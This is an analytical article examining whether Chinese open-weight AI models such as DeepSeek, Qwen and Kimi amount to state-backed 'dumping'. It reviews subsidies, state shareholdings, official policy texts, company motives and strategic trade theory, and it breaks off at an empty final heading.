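# Open-weight AI models as state industrial strategy and their effects on global AI development

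## What open-weight models are, and the claim that they are a state strategy

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer publishes as a file, which anyone with powerful enough computers can download, run and alter. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. The best known of these companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). The leading American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Because the Chinese state supports its AI industry and encourages open release, some American politicians and analysts describe the free Chinese models as dumping, meaning subsidised exports that ruin foreign competitors and leave users dependent on China. Others dispute nearly every part of that description.

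### Weights, training and inference

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights determine how the model responds to any input. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

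Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Training is a huge one-time expense for each model, whereas inference costs a little for every request, in chips and electricity. Developers usually charge for use by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, its current flagship, on 23 October 2026, it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That day, OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A developer that releases a model's weights makes the result of its training free, but whoever runs the model still has to pay for inference.

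Customers of a closed model send their requests over the internet and never receive the weights. An open-weight release includes the weights, but usually not the training data or training code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model or check what went into it. A release that also includes the training data and code is fully open source. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes such releases as uncommon. Politicians and journalists often call both kinds "open source", which hides the fact that a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines for years without knowing what data the developer used to train it.

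A model's licence sets out what people may do with its weights. In 2024 Alibaba licensed some Qwen models for research only. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in 2025, have licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Under these licences, people can train the weights further on their own data and publish or sell the resulting derivative model.

### Who earns money from a released model

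The developer can still sell access to its own copy of the model through subscriptions and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It may also own a product that sells better when the model is free, which economists call a complement. Alibaba, for example, is China's leading cloud provider, and a customer who adopts Qwen may well rent Alibaba's computers to run it. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no such cloud business. Meinhardt and colleagues say they work with clients across other companies' clouds, and consider the long-term prospects of all these strategies uncertain.

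Hosts also earn money from open-weight models, by running them on their own computers and selling access. A host can do this whether or not it made the model, and under the most permissive licences it owes the developer nothing. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts that at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

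Companies that build applications also use open-weight models. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot base model and sold it under its own name. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States and has paid nothing to any Chinese developer.

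Moonshot's position in July 2026 suggests one reason a developer would let others profit in this way. The company unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had already paid for. Chan thinks American export controls on advanced chips make releasing weights more attractive to Chinese developers but do not fully explain why they do it.

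### How Chinese developers took the lead, and how far behind they are

Meta made open weights popular when it released Llama in 2023, and many Chinese developers started by building on Llama. They were under pressure because the US government had restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, and because OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a month later had led Chinese commentators to ask why the breakthrough had not come from China.

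On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its quality and low running cost shocked investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is probably too strong, since at least 72 local government agencies in China had reportedly built DeepSeek models into their systems by March 2025. But their contrast with 2026 is fair, because the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

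Alibaba's Qwen, offered in many sizes, spread more quietly. In September 2025 it overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Meta has moved at least partly away from open weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through an API. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Two committees of the US House of Representatives had already opened an investigation that April into American companies' use of Chinese models, and they published their joint report on 20 November.

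*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different years, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the closed models with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 177 days behind.

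The three-month figure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. On another index from the same testing firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at its October launch. "Level with the frontier" and "three months behind" are both defensible descriptions of the same model, six weeks apart. The lag also depends on the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, may also have reached any given score earlier with models they kept private.

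The lags have not narrowed steadily either. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up" because by the time open models master a task, closed ones can do something more valuable. This partly supports the argument about dumping, since a free model three months behind can replace a paid one in many uses. It also weakens the argument, since customers who need the best available model still have to buy it from a closed lab.

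### The dumping claim in five steps

In trade law, dumping means exporting a product below its normal value, which authorities measure by the price at home or by the cost of production. Predatory pricing, a neighbouring idea from competition law, means pricing below cost to drive out rivals and raising prices afterwards. The charge against Chinese models borrows from both. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

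1. The Chinese state subsidises its AI developers.
2. The subsidy lets them offer models below cost.
3. The low price injures rivals, above all the American closed labs.
4. Users build the cheap models into their products until leaving is hard.
5. China then recovers what it spent, in money or in influence.

The fullest official statement of this claim is *Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), a joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, write that leading Chinese developers absorb heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. They add that China's State Council, its cabinet, has ordered that an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" be built. State money for AI does not by itself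 prove an export plan. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told the Select Committee that Beijing is pursuing the whole chain from chips to applications. A government with that aim would have reason to fund model developers even if no foreigner downloaded their models.

The chairmen write that American developers struggle to match Chinese developers' prices. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. These two accusations are in tension, because a developer that acquires abilities cheaply, fairly or not, has lower costs and can charge little without selling at a loss.

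In *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, an opinion piece from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Peter Burns makes the most forceful case that open-weight models harm China's rivals. American labs fund training with money that investors expect to earn back from token sales, which works only while models that capable are scarce. Once anyone can download an equivalent, Burns argues, the margin disappears, investors lose their reason to fund the next model, and China gains time to overtake. Burns anticipates the objection that every technology eventually becomes a cheap commodity, and answers that the timing makes this a weapon. If margins collapsed in 2032, after the labs had earned back their investment, that would be a sign of a maturing industry, but a collapse now would come in the middle of the build-out. The argument explains why the harm could be serious, but it does not show that anyone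 in Beijing chose the moment. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same threat to the labs' margins as simply the result of open models being capable and cheap.

The argument about dependence rests on switching costs, the money, time and quality a user loses by changing supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen cite the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread among small American carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026).

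Economists call the last step recoupment, which means earning back the losses from a period of low prices. The chairmen believe it has begun, citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer later decides, so the return would have to come from newer models, from complements such as cloud computing, or in a form other than money. Burns's version of the claim avoids this problem because Burns sees the weakening of the American labs as a reward already gained.

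There are three alternatives to the dumping claim. The first is that these are ordinary firms that started late and short of chips, and they give away weights to win users and a reputation. The second is that the models are a commons that benefits everyone, especially people in countries that cannot afford to train their own. Xi Jinping used similar language in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". The third is unplanned overinvestment, in which too many developers, some with local government money, have built more capacity than they can sell at prices that cover their costs.

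Some of the evidence fits these readings better than it fits a central strategy. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and, as far as Meinhardt and colleagues could establish, had little or no direct state support. More than a dozen competing Chinese organisations release powerful models. Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models before the company released open ones in June 2025, partly because of competitors' success with theirs. But a firm can take subsidies while it is catching up, so evidence for one reading seldom refutes another.

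Testing the five steps separately is more useful. State budgets and shareholder registers help show whether there is a subsidy, and developers' costs help show whether prices are below cost. The revenue and investment of closed labs show whether anyone has suffered injury. Dependence can be measured by what users spend to change models, and recoupment by what developers later charge or withhold. Some steps may well hold while others fail. Subsidies could be large while the American labs keep growing, or users could find the models so easy to leave that nobody can make them pay later. The House chairmen's case depends on all five steps. Burns's depends only on subsidy, low prices and injury, and the CNAS warning could be right even if China had never spent money on open models.

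## How the Chinese state supports its AI developers, and who decides to release

The dumping claim rests partly on subsidies, and Chinese governments certainly subsidise AI, through cheap power, computing vouchers, investment funds, public purchasing and free data. The total is hard to calculate, partly because provinces and cities run many of the schemes. Most of this support would also reach a developer that kept its model weights secret, so whether it leads developers to release them is a separate question.

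### Cheap power, vouchers and data

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. A model developer that rents computers from these companies benefits only if they pass on some of the discount. Data centres in these regions were using just 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, which suggests that cheap power alone did not attract enough customers. DeepSeek is reportedly building its own large data centre in Inner Mongolia and might qualify for such a discount.

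Computing vouchers reach developers more directly. Provincial governments issue them to cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost of renting cloud computers to train a model, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Vouchers matter most to small companies that rent their computers. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the government also promises to encourage "government procurement of computing services and computing power leasing" (Euclera's translation) and to reduce computing costs for small and medium-sized firms.

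Luong reports that Beijing subsidises users' access to models through APIs and buys licences for trained models, partly because Chinese customers are unwilling to pay much for software. These payments give developers revenue at home but don't directly benefit a foreign company that downloads Qwen, so they only weakly support the charge that China subsidises exports.

The government also supports developers with public data. In March 2025 it created a national platform for registering public data, and it funds large open datasets such as FlagData, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In the Five-Year Plan, it also promises high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance, the fields where officials want Chinese companies to use AI.

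Support tied specifically to openness is much smaller. Luong writes that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested "millions" in open-source AI. Beijing's city plan set a target of three to five advanced base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged developers to make such models open, according to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded the nonprofit OpenAtom Foundation in 2020 with the backing of China's industry ministry. The research firm China Policy explains that the foundation hosts open-source projects and sits on the committees that write national standards for them, which makes it easier for state-owned companies to buy the results.

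By contrast, a power discount or a training voucher is worth as much to a closed developer as to an open one, and neither Luong nor Kotasthane and colleagues describe releasing weights as a condition of this support. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, it would probably keep most of whatever public support it has.

### State shareholders

The largest sums are in state investment funds, which cover far more than language models. Chan puts China's new national venture capital fund at $138 billion and names robotics as one of its main targets. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors has passed $150 billion since 2014. Better chips eventually help model developers, but they would help developers that keep their weights private just as much.

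The best evidence on the labs themselves comes from share registers. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the ownership of five independent developers, as of 6 August 2026, through each fund and partnership to the people or government bodies behind it.

| Developer | Founders' position | State holdings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 81.6%, Liang Wenfeng | 0.28%, a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | 51.8%, Yang Zhilin | 18.1%, across eighteen government bodies |
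| Z.ai | 30.2%, eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares, with extra votes for Yan Junjie | None listed |
| StepFun | Awaiting a new register | Shanghai state funds and others; percentages not yet available |

Moonshot's figure is the most striking, because none of the eighteen bodies appears on the company's own register. But the largest holder among them, with 7.4 percent, is the national pension fund, and a pension fund has reasons unrelated to industrial policy to buy shares in a fast-growing company. The percentages also apply only to Moonshot's Beijing company. Foreign venture investors usually hold their shares in a parent company registered abroad, which Chinese filings do not cover, so the state's share of the whole business may well be lower.

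Until the spring of 2026, DeepSeek relied entirely on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported. It then raised about 51 billion yuan in June, with 2 percent coming from state investors. In October it raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), with 27 percent coming from state investors, according to The Information's figures as relayed in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. The state's share of the October round was roughly 28 billion yuan, more than Tencent has invested in DeepSeek across both rounds.

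State investment in DeepSeek did not buy control. Registry records in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) show that the partnership holding the new investors' money owns 17.3 percent of the company, which leaves the state investors among them with a little under 5 percent. Neither the state investors nor Tencent and the other private investors have votes. The one known exception is the national AI fund, which invested about a billion yuan in June. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information, described that fund as the only investor exempt from the five-year lock-up and the ban on voting.

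Such an investment is a subsidy only if the state fund overpays for its shares or buys when nobody else will. DeepSeek had other willing investors. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each put 10 billion yuan into its October round, and the company doubled its target partway through. In June the national fund got better terms than the private investors did, which looks more like the state acquiring some influence over DeepSeek than subsidizing it.

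Kotasthane and colleagues describe a broader subsidy that does not appear in share registers. China restricts how households can move savings abroad, and state-owned banks hold much of the money, so the government can direct a large pool of cheap capital towards favoured industries. They think this encouraged far too many companies to enter the market. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator. If they are right, cheap capital lowers costs for the whole Chinese industry, including companies that never received a grant, but the size of the saving is very hard to estimate.

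The House Homeland Security Committee is therefore right that state funds and state-owned shareholders back several of the leading developers. Its view that state help lets labs bear their losses is less well supported, at least for DeepSeek. Technology companies supplied about 42 percent of DeepSeek's money across the two funding rounds, and state investors supplied about 19 percent.

### The comparison with American money

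Even with this help, Chinese developers have less to spend than their American rivals. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the American companies' average. For 2025, Luong cites an estimate of at least $350 billion for the same four companies and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, although another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion.

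The American government also funds AI. Kotasthane and colleagues put China's state-led investment in chips since 2014 at about three times what Congress allocated under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Luong also mentions federal research grants and the Genesis Mission, in which 17 national laboratories work with companies and universities on AI for science. American companies also have far more private money than Chinese ones.

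A lab with patient shareholders can charge less than its full costs, just as a lab with a state grant can. Investors in a closed lab may accept years of losses in the hope of owning a dominant business later, as Burns's argument assumes. Low prices combined with losses are therefore poor evidence of state support on their own.

Private investors can lose patience when losses continue, and Beijing wants investors who will not. In its August 2025 policy on AI, the State Council called for more "long-term capital, patient capital, and strategic capital" and for better ways of sharing investors' risks. If state funds kept funding a lab after private investors had given up on it, that would be much clearer evidence of subsidy than anything in DeepSeek's recent funding.

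### What the official texts say about openness

The Chinese government supported open-source software long before anyone released a chatbot's weights. In the early 2000s, it funded a version of the Linux operating system to replace Microsoft Windows. Its 2017 AI plan, as Luong describes it, aimed to promote open-source platforms and closer links between companies and universities, and the 2021 five-year plan continued the policy. The main worry was dependence on foreign technology. China Policy quotes Chinese writers who warned in 2019 and 2021 that Google and Meta controlled the leading software tools for building AI, and that American sanctions could suddenly cut off updates.

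The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ Initiative, is the most important text for the dumping claim. Item 11 is the closest passage to the "international influence" that the House chairmen quote. It directs officials to build an open-source ecosystem that is open to the world and to "develop internationally influential open-source projects and development tools", in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

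So the quotation is fair, and Beijing plainly wants foreigners to use Chinese open-source AI. But the item does not mention low prices, foreign competitors or keeping users dependent. Much of it concerns domestic incentives, such as encouraging universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The document as a whole is mainly about getting Chinese industry, schools and hospitals to use AI, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

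In another part of the initiative, on foreign countries, the State Council describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and promises to help countries of the Global South build up their own abilities. The 15th Five-Year Plan repeats much of this, with commitments to strengthen the open-source ecosystem at home and, under the heading of global cooperation, to speed up "globally open-source technology systems and community ecosystems". A related policy on manufacturing sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

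Governments seldom publish plans to make other countries dependent on them, so the absence of such a plan from these texts proves little. The House committee relies instead on researchers at a state academy. Kotasthane and colleagues cite similar writing in a 2025 special issue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Bulletin*, where Yanjun Wu listed "acquiring users through open source" among the lessons of DeepSeek's success. This is good evidence that people close to the government saw the strategic value of open models, but Wu was drawing lessons from something a private company had already done.

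### The companies moved first

*Two Loops* is the most detailed case for treating openness as a strategy. Luong describes two cycles that reinforce each other. In the first, free models attract developers worldwide, who adapt and improve them, which attracts more developers. In the second, Chinese factories and robotics companies use the models and collect data that nobody could scrape from the internet, and that data helps improve the models. American chip controls may slow the training of large models but do little to stop the second cycle.

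The paper has a section headed "Beijing's Blueprint", and Luong believes that sustained state support helped the open models develop. But Luong also calls it "an open question" whether China preferred openness or was forced into it. The two cycles would benefit China either way, so an explanation of why openness works is not evidence that anyone planned it. Luong writes less about who made the decisions than about their effects.

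Kotasthane and colleagues collect company leaders' own accounts of their motives. In a 2024 interview, Liang called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. Liang also argued that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection. Founders tend to describe their motives favorably, but Liang kept to this position in 2026, when DeepSeek had outside investors to satisfy for the first time. Fortune (2026) reported that Liang told at least one meeting of these investors that DeepSeek would go on developing open-source models.

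In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said that for a company with a leading model, releasing it "would very likely be irrational", but that laggards might do it. Moonshot later fell behind DeepSeek and released Kimi K2 with open weights in 2025. When asked that August whether this was belief or market tactics, Yang said it was both, and gave the example of a start-up that builds a legal agent on top of K2. I found no mention of the state in either statement.

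Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, gives demand for its cloud business as a reason for releasing open models. He has also said that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's AI team cancelled their holiday travel and slept at the office until they had a competitive model to ship. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, says of Chinese companies in general, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." These accounts suggest that the companies watch one another closely, which fits Yang Zhilin's remark about laggards.

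The timing also suggests that companies chose openness before the state encouraged it. In the Epoch AI data that Luong uses, open Chinese models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before the AI+ Initiative. WireScreen found that none of the five developers it studied began as a state-owned company and that state investors arrived later. Interconnects argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and that companies chose openness to catch up with American rivals and win users quickly. "Fringe" seems too strong given the national AI plan of 2017, but that plan promoted open-source platforms in general. Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the party-state had a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the government noticed how well the world had received the model and decided to encourage more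 like it.

### Whether scarce computing power explains it

A third explanation is a shortage of chips, rather than strategy or belief. Under American export controls, a lab may have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve its customers, so it lets others run the model. The best example is Moonshot, which stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main explanation. They accept that inference, unlike training, needs more chips with every new user, but they point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers and argue that older chips can handle ordinary requests well enough. They add that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company and releases more models than anyone, while smaller start-ups with fewer chips often tried to keep their models closed. Meta faced no export controls when it released Llama.

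The Alibaba example shows that a company can have good reasons to release weights without any shortage of chips. But a shortage may still have affected Moonshot, which has no large cloud business to fall back on. The idle data centres are weaker evidence. Luong's figure of 20 to 30 percent comes from a July 2025 report, a year before Moonshot turned customers away, and it covers a few inland regions. Spare machines in Gansu are of little use to a lab in Beijing if they have the wrong chips or respond too slowly. Officials seem to recognise a mismatch, since both the AI+ Initiative and the Five-Year Plan call for better matching of computing supply with demand.

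More recent evidence suggests good chips are still scarce. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) called computing power the round's central priority. Scarcity probably makes releasing models more attractive to the start-ups, as Chan has argued, and matters much less to Alibaba.

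### Permission and command

Since 2025 the state has been making rules for open models. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their services could shape public opinion. China Policy reports that the regulator can also penalise websites hosting open-source projects that are slow to remove problematic models. In March 2026 the OpenAtom Foundation elected as its chair Xie Shaofeng, who had spent two decades at the industry ministry.

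These powers give Beijing something close to a veto. It subdued its largest technology companies in a crackdown that began in late 2020, and no AI developer can expect to defy it for long. Reports that regulators have discussed limits on foreign downloads suggest that they know they could restrict releases. When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model today, the government has at least decided not to stop it.

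China has a state strategy to fund AI and spread its use, and since 2025 that strategy has openly included making Chinese open-source AI influential abroad. But the companies began releasing their models for their own reasons. Although the state can block a release, on the available evidence the companies still decide which models to release and when. The House committee's finding that open-weight distribution is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" goes further than this evidence because it treats the whole development as the government's plan. DeepSeek made its most famous release with its founder's money, which is a reason to doubt that a change in subsidies would end the releases.

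## What strategic trade theory predicts about subsidised and free exports

Economists traditionally saw an export subsidy as a gift from one country's taxpayers to another country's buyers. In a market with many sellers, competition pushes the price down to the cost of the last unit, so a country that pays its firms to sell more abroad loses money on the extra sales. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) says that if foreigners want to subsidise what we consume, "so much the better for us". But the paper also identifies an exception, which became the core of strategic trade theory and is the best theoretical reason to think a government could profit by backing its AI companies. The exception depends on the exporter earning a profit on its sales, so it is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download for free.

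### How an export subsidy can pay for itself

When only a few firms sell a product, each can charge more than the product costs to make. Extra sales then bring in profit, and a government may be able to shift some of that profit from a foreign firm to a domestic one.

Suppose two firms from different countries sell an identical product in a third country. Each unit costs 40 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If the firms sell x and y units, the first firm makes a profit of (100 − x − y − 40) times x. Each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

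The first firm earns most when x = (60 − y)/2, and the second when y = (60 − x)/2. Both conditions hold only if each firm sells 20 units. The price is then 60, and each firm earns 20 × 20 = 400.

If the first government now pays its firm 15 for every unit it sells, the firm's cost per unit falls to 25 and its best choice becomes x = (75 − y)/2, while the rival's rule stays the same. The subsidised firm sells 30 units, the rival sells 15, and the price falls to 55. The subsidised firm earns 900, of which 450 came from taxpayers, so its country nets 450, which is 50 more than before. The rival's profit falls to 225. Buyers' surplus, the gap between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, rises from 800 to 1,012.5.

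Without the subsidy, the firm could announce that it would sell 30 units, but the rival would have no reason to believe it. If the rival did believe it and cut back to 15, the firm would earn more by selling only 22.5. The subsidy makes the announcement believable because selling 30 is now in the firm's interest. Brander and Spencer prove that the best subsidy always moves the home firm to the position it would hold if it could commit to its sales before the rival chose. In this example, the best subsidy is 15 per unit, because a subsidy of s per unit leaves the country with 400 + 20s/3 − 2s²/9, which peaks at s = 15 and falls back to 400 at s = 30.

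The assumption that the buyers live in a third country matters for AI, because Americans are both large users of Chinese models and China's main competitors. In the example, the subsidy costs the rival firm 175 and gives buyers 212.5. If more than about 82 percent of the buyers lived in the rival's country, that country would gain overall, although its firm would still lose. But the example covers only one period, so it leaves out Burns's argument that American labs need current profits to attract the money for future models.

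### Price competition, retaliation and too many firms

The result depends heavily on how firms compete. Eaton and Grossman showed in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986) that if firms compete by setting prices (Bertrand competition), the best policy is generally an export tax.

A second example shows why. Suppose the two products differ slightly, each unit still costs 40, and each firm sells 100 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Without a subsidy, both firms charge 60 and earn 800. If one government pays a subsidy of 15 per unit, its firm cuts its price to 52. The rival responds by cutting its own price to 58, which wins back some customers. After deducting the subsidy, the subsidising country earns 648, down from 800. If the government instead imposes an export tax of 3.75 per unit, its firm charges 62, the rival raises its price to 60.5, and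 the country earns 803, including the tax revenue. The best policy is now an export tax rather than a subsidy, although the gain is small.

AI developers publish prices per token and change them often, which looks like price competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points to a marketplace where the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and capabilities. But a developer cannot serve more requests than its chips allow. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that when firms build capacity first and then compete on price, the outcome can be the same as under Cournot competition. AI probably has elements of both price and Cournot competition, so a government could not be sure even whether to subsidise or tax.

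A subsidy is less attractive when the other country retaliates. In the first example, if one country pays 15 per unit, the other does best by paying 11.25, which raises its net return from 225 to about 253. When each country's subsidy is the best response to the other's, both pay 12 per unit and net 288, compared with 400 without subsidies. Buyers' surplus rises to 1,152. If the two countries could agree to tax their exports by 15 per unit, each would net 450 at the buyers' expense. Brander and Spencer conclude that both governments have a reason to subsidise even though this leaves them jointly worse off.

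The example also assumes that each country has one firm. If the subsidising country has two, they compete with each other as well as with the foreign firm, and together they sell 30 units without a subsidy. A subsidy would only push them to undercut each other. With three home firms, the government would do better to tax them. More generally, under these assumptions a subsidy pays only if the home country has no more firms than its rivals do. This counts against the idea that Beijing is maximising its export profits, because more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models, while only three or so American labs lead the closed market. A government following the theory would restrain its developers rather than give computing vouchers to new ones.

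Brander and Spencer also assume that the government understands the industry and can commit to a subsidy before firms choose their sales. In the example, any subsidy above 30 leaves the country worse off than no subsidy, and officials would need good figures for costs and demand to find that limit.

A government considering a subsidy would also have to account for its effect on other industries. Dixit and Grossman's *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries* examines what happens when several profitable export industries need the same scarce input. If a government subsidises one, that industry bids up the input's price and the others shrink. For AI, the scarce input might be experienced engineers or advanced chips. A subsidy that raises model developers' profits could reduce those of Chinese robotics or car companies that need the same engineers.

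### Learning and network effects

Paul Krugman's 1984 paper *Import Protection as Export Promotion* gives governments another reason to act. In some industries, a firm's unit costs fall as it produces more, because its workers learn or because it can spread research spending over more sales. If a government reserves the home market for its own firm, the extra sales lower that firm's costs and help it win customers abroad. The foreign rival loses sales, so its costs rise, or fall more slowly, and the home firm's advantage grows.

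Richard Baldwin and Krugman later tested this idea on the competition between American and Japanese makers of 16K memory chips from 1978 to 1983. They built a model with strong learning effects, calibrated it to the actual rivalry, and simulated what would have happened if the Japanese market had been open. In the simulation, Japanese firms without protection were uncompetitive both at home and abroad. Baldwin and Krugman still found that protection left Japan worse off overall, so a policy can create an export industry and still harm the country that adopts it. This result comes from a simulation of one product and depends on the model used, but it is a reason not to treat market share as proof of national gain.

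A chip maker learns from every chip it makes, and a developer that sells access through an API can learn from its customers' requests, as far as its terms allow. The developer of an open-weight model does not see the requests sent to other companies that host it. When an American host runs Kimi on its own computers, Moonshot learns from that use only if others publish what they discover, for instance as derivative models or faster ways to run the weights. Moonshot's competitors can use those improvements too.

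The other addition is the network externality, a gain in a product's value to each user as more people use it. In 1986 Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed how products with this property compete over two periods. A firm may sell below cost in the first period because later users will pay more for a product that already has many users. For example, it might sell a product that costs 10 to make for 6 this year if that allows it to charge 15 next year.

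For this to work, someone must own the technology and be able to collect the later revenue. Katz and Shapiro call such an owner a sponsor. They found that when only one of two competing technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored technology has a strategic advantage and may win even if it is inferior. Under a permissive licence, nobody can charge later users for a released model, so closed models have the clearest sponsor. A Chinese developer could still act as a sponsor if it expected early users to buy its next model or its cloud services.

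*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) combines network effects with subsidies. Its model has two firms, one in an exporting country and one in the importing country, where all the customers live. Each government subsidises its own firm's research, and the importing government can also tax or subsidise the foreign firm's sales. The parameter b measures how strongly use by others raises a product's value. If the rival's output is fixed, network effects multiply any change in a firm's sales by 1/(1 − b), so at b = 0.5 they double it. The parameter m measures how closely the two products substitute for each other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

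Buyers ignore the benefit that their own use brings to others, so without intervention they use too little of the product. A research subsidy can correct this. It can also just help one firm take the other's customers. Which effect dominates depends on b and m:

- When network effects are weak, competing subsidies lower the two countries' combined welfare.
- When the products are moderate substitutes (m = 0.25), the importing country gains and the exporting country loses, however strong the network effects are within the range the model allows.
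- When the products are nearly unrelated (m = 0.01) or complement each other, strong network effects can leave both countries better off than with no intervention at all.

Hashimzade and Sun chose their numbers to illustrate the possibilities, not to match any real industry. But a free Chinese model and a paid American one are fairly close substitutes for many tasks, which points towards the case where the exporting country loses. An open model and a cloud service are complements, so subsidising both might benefit both countries. In the model, the importing government's tax can reduce the foreign firm's sales and research, but a free download has no sales revenue to tax, so the tax would have no effect.

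### What changes when the product is free

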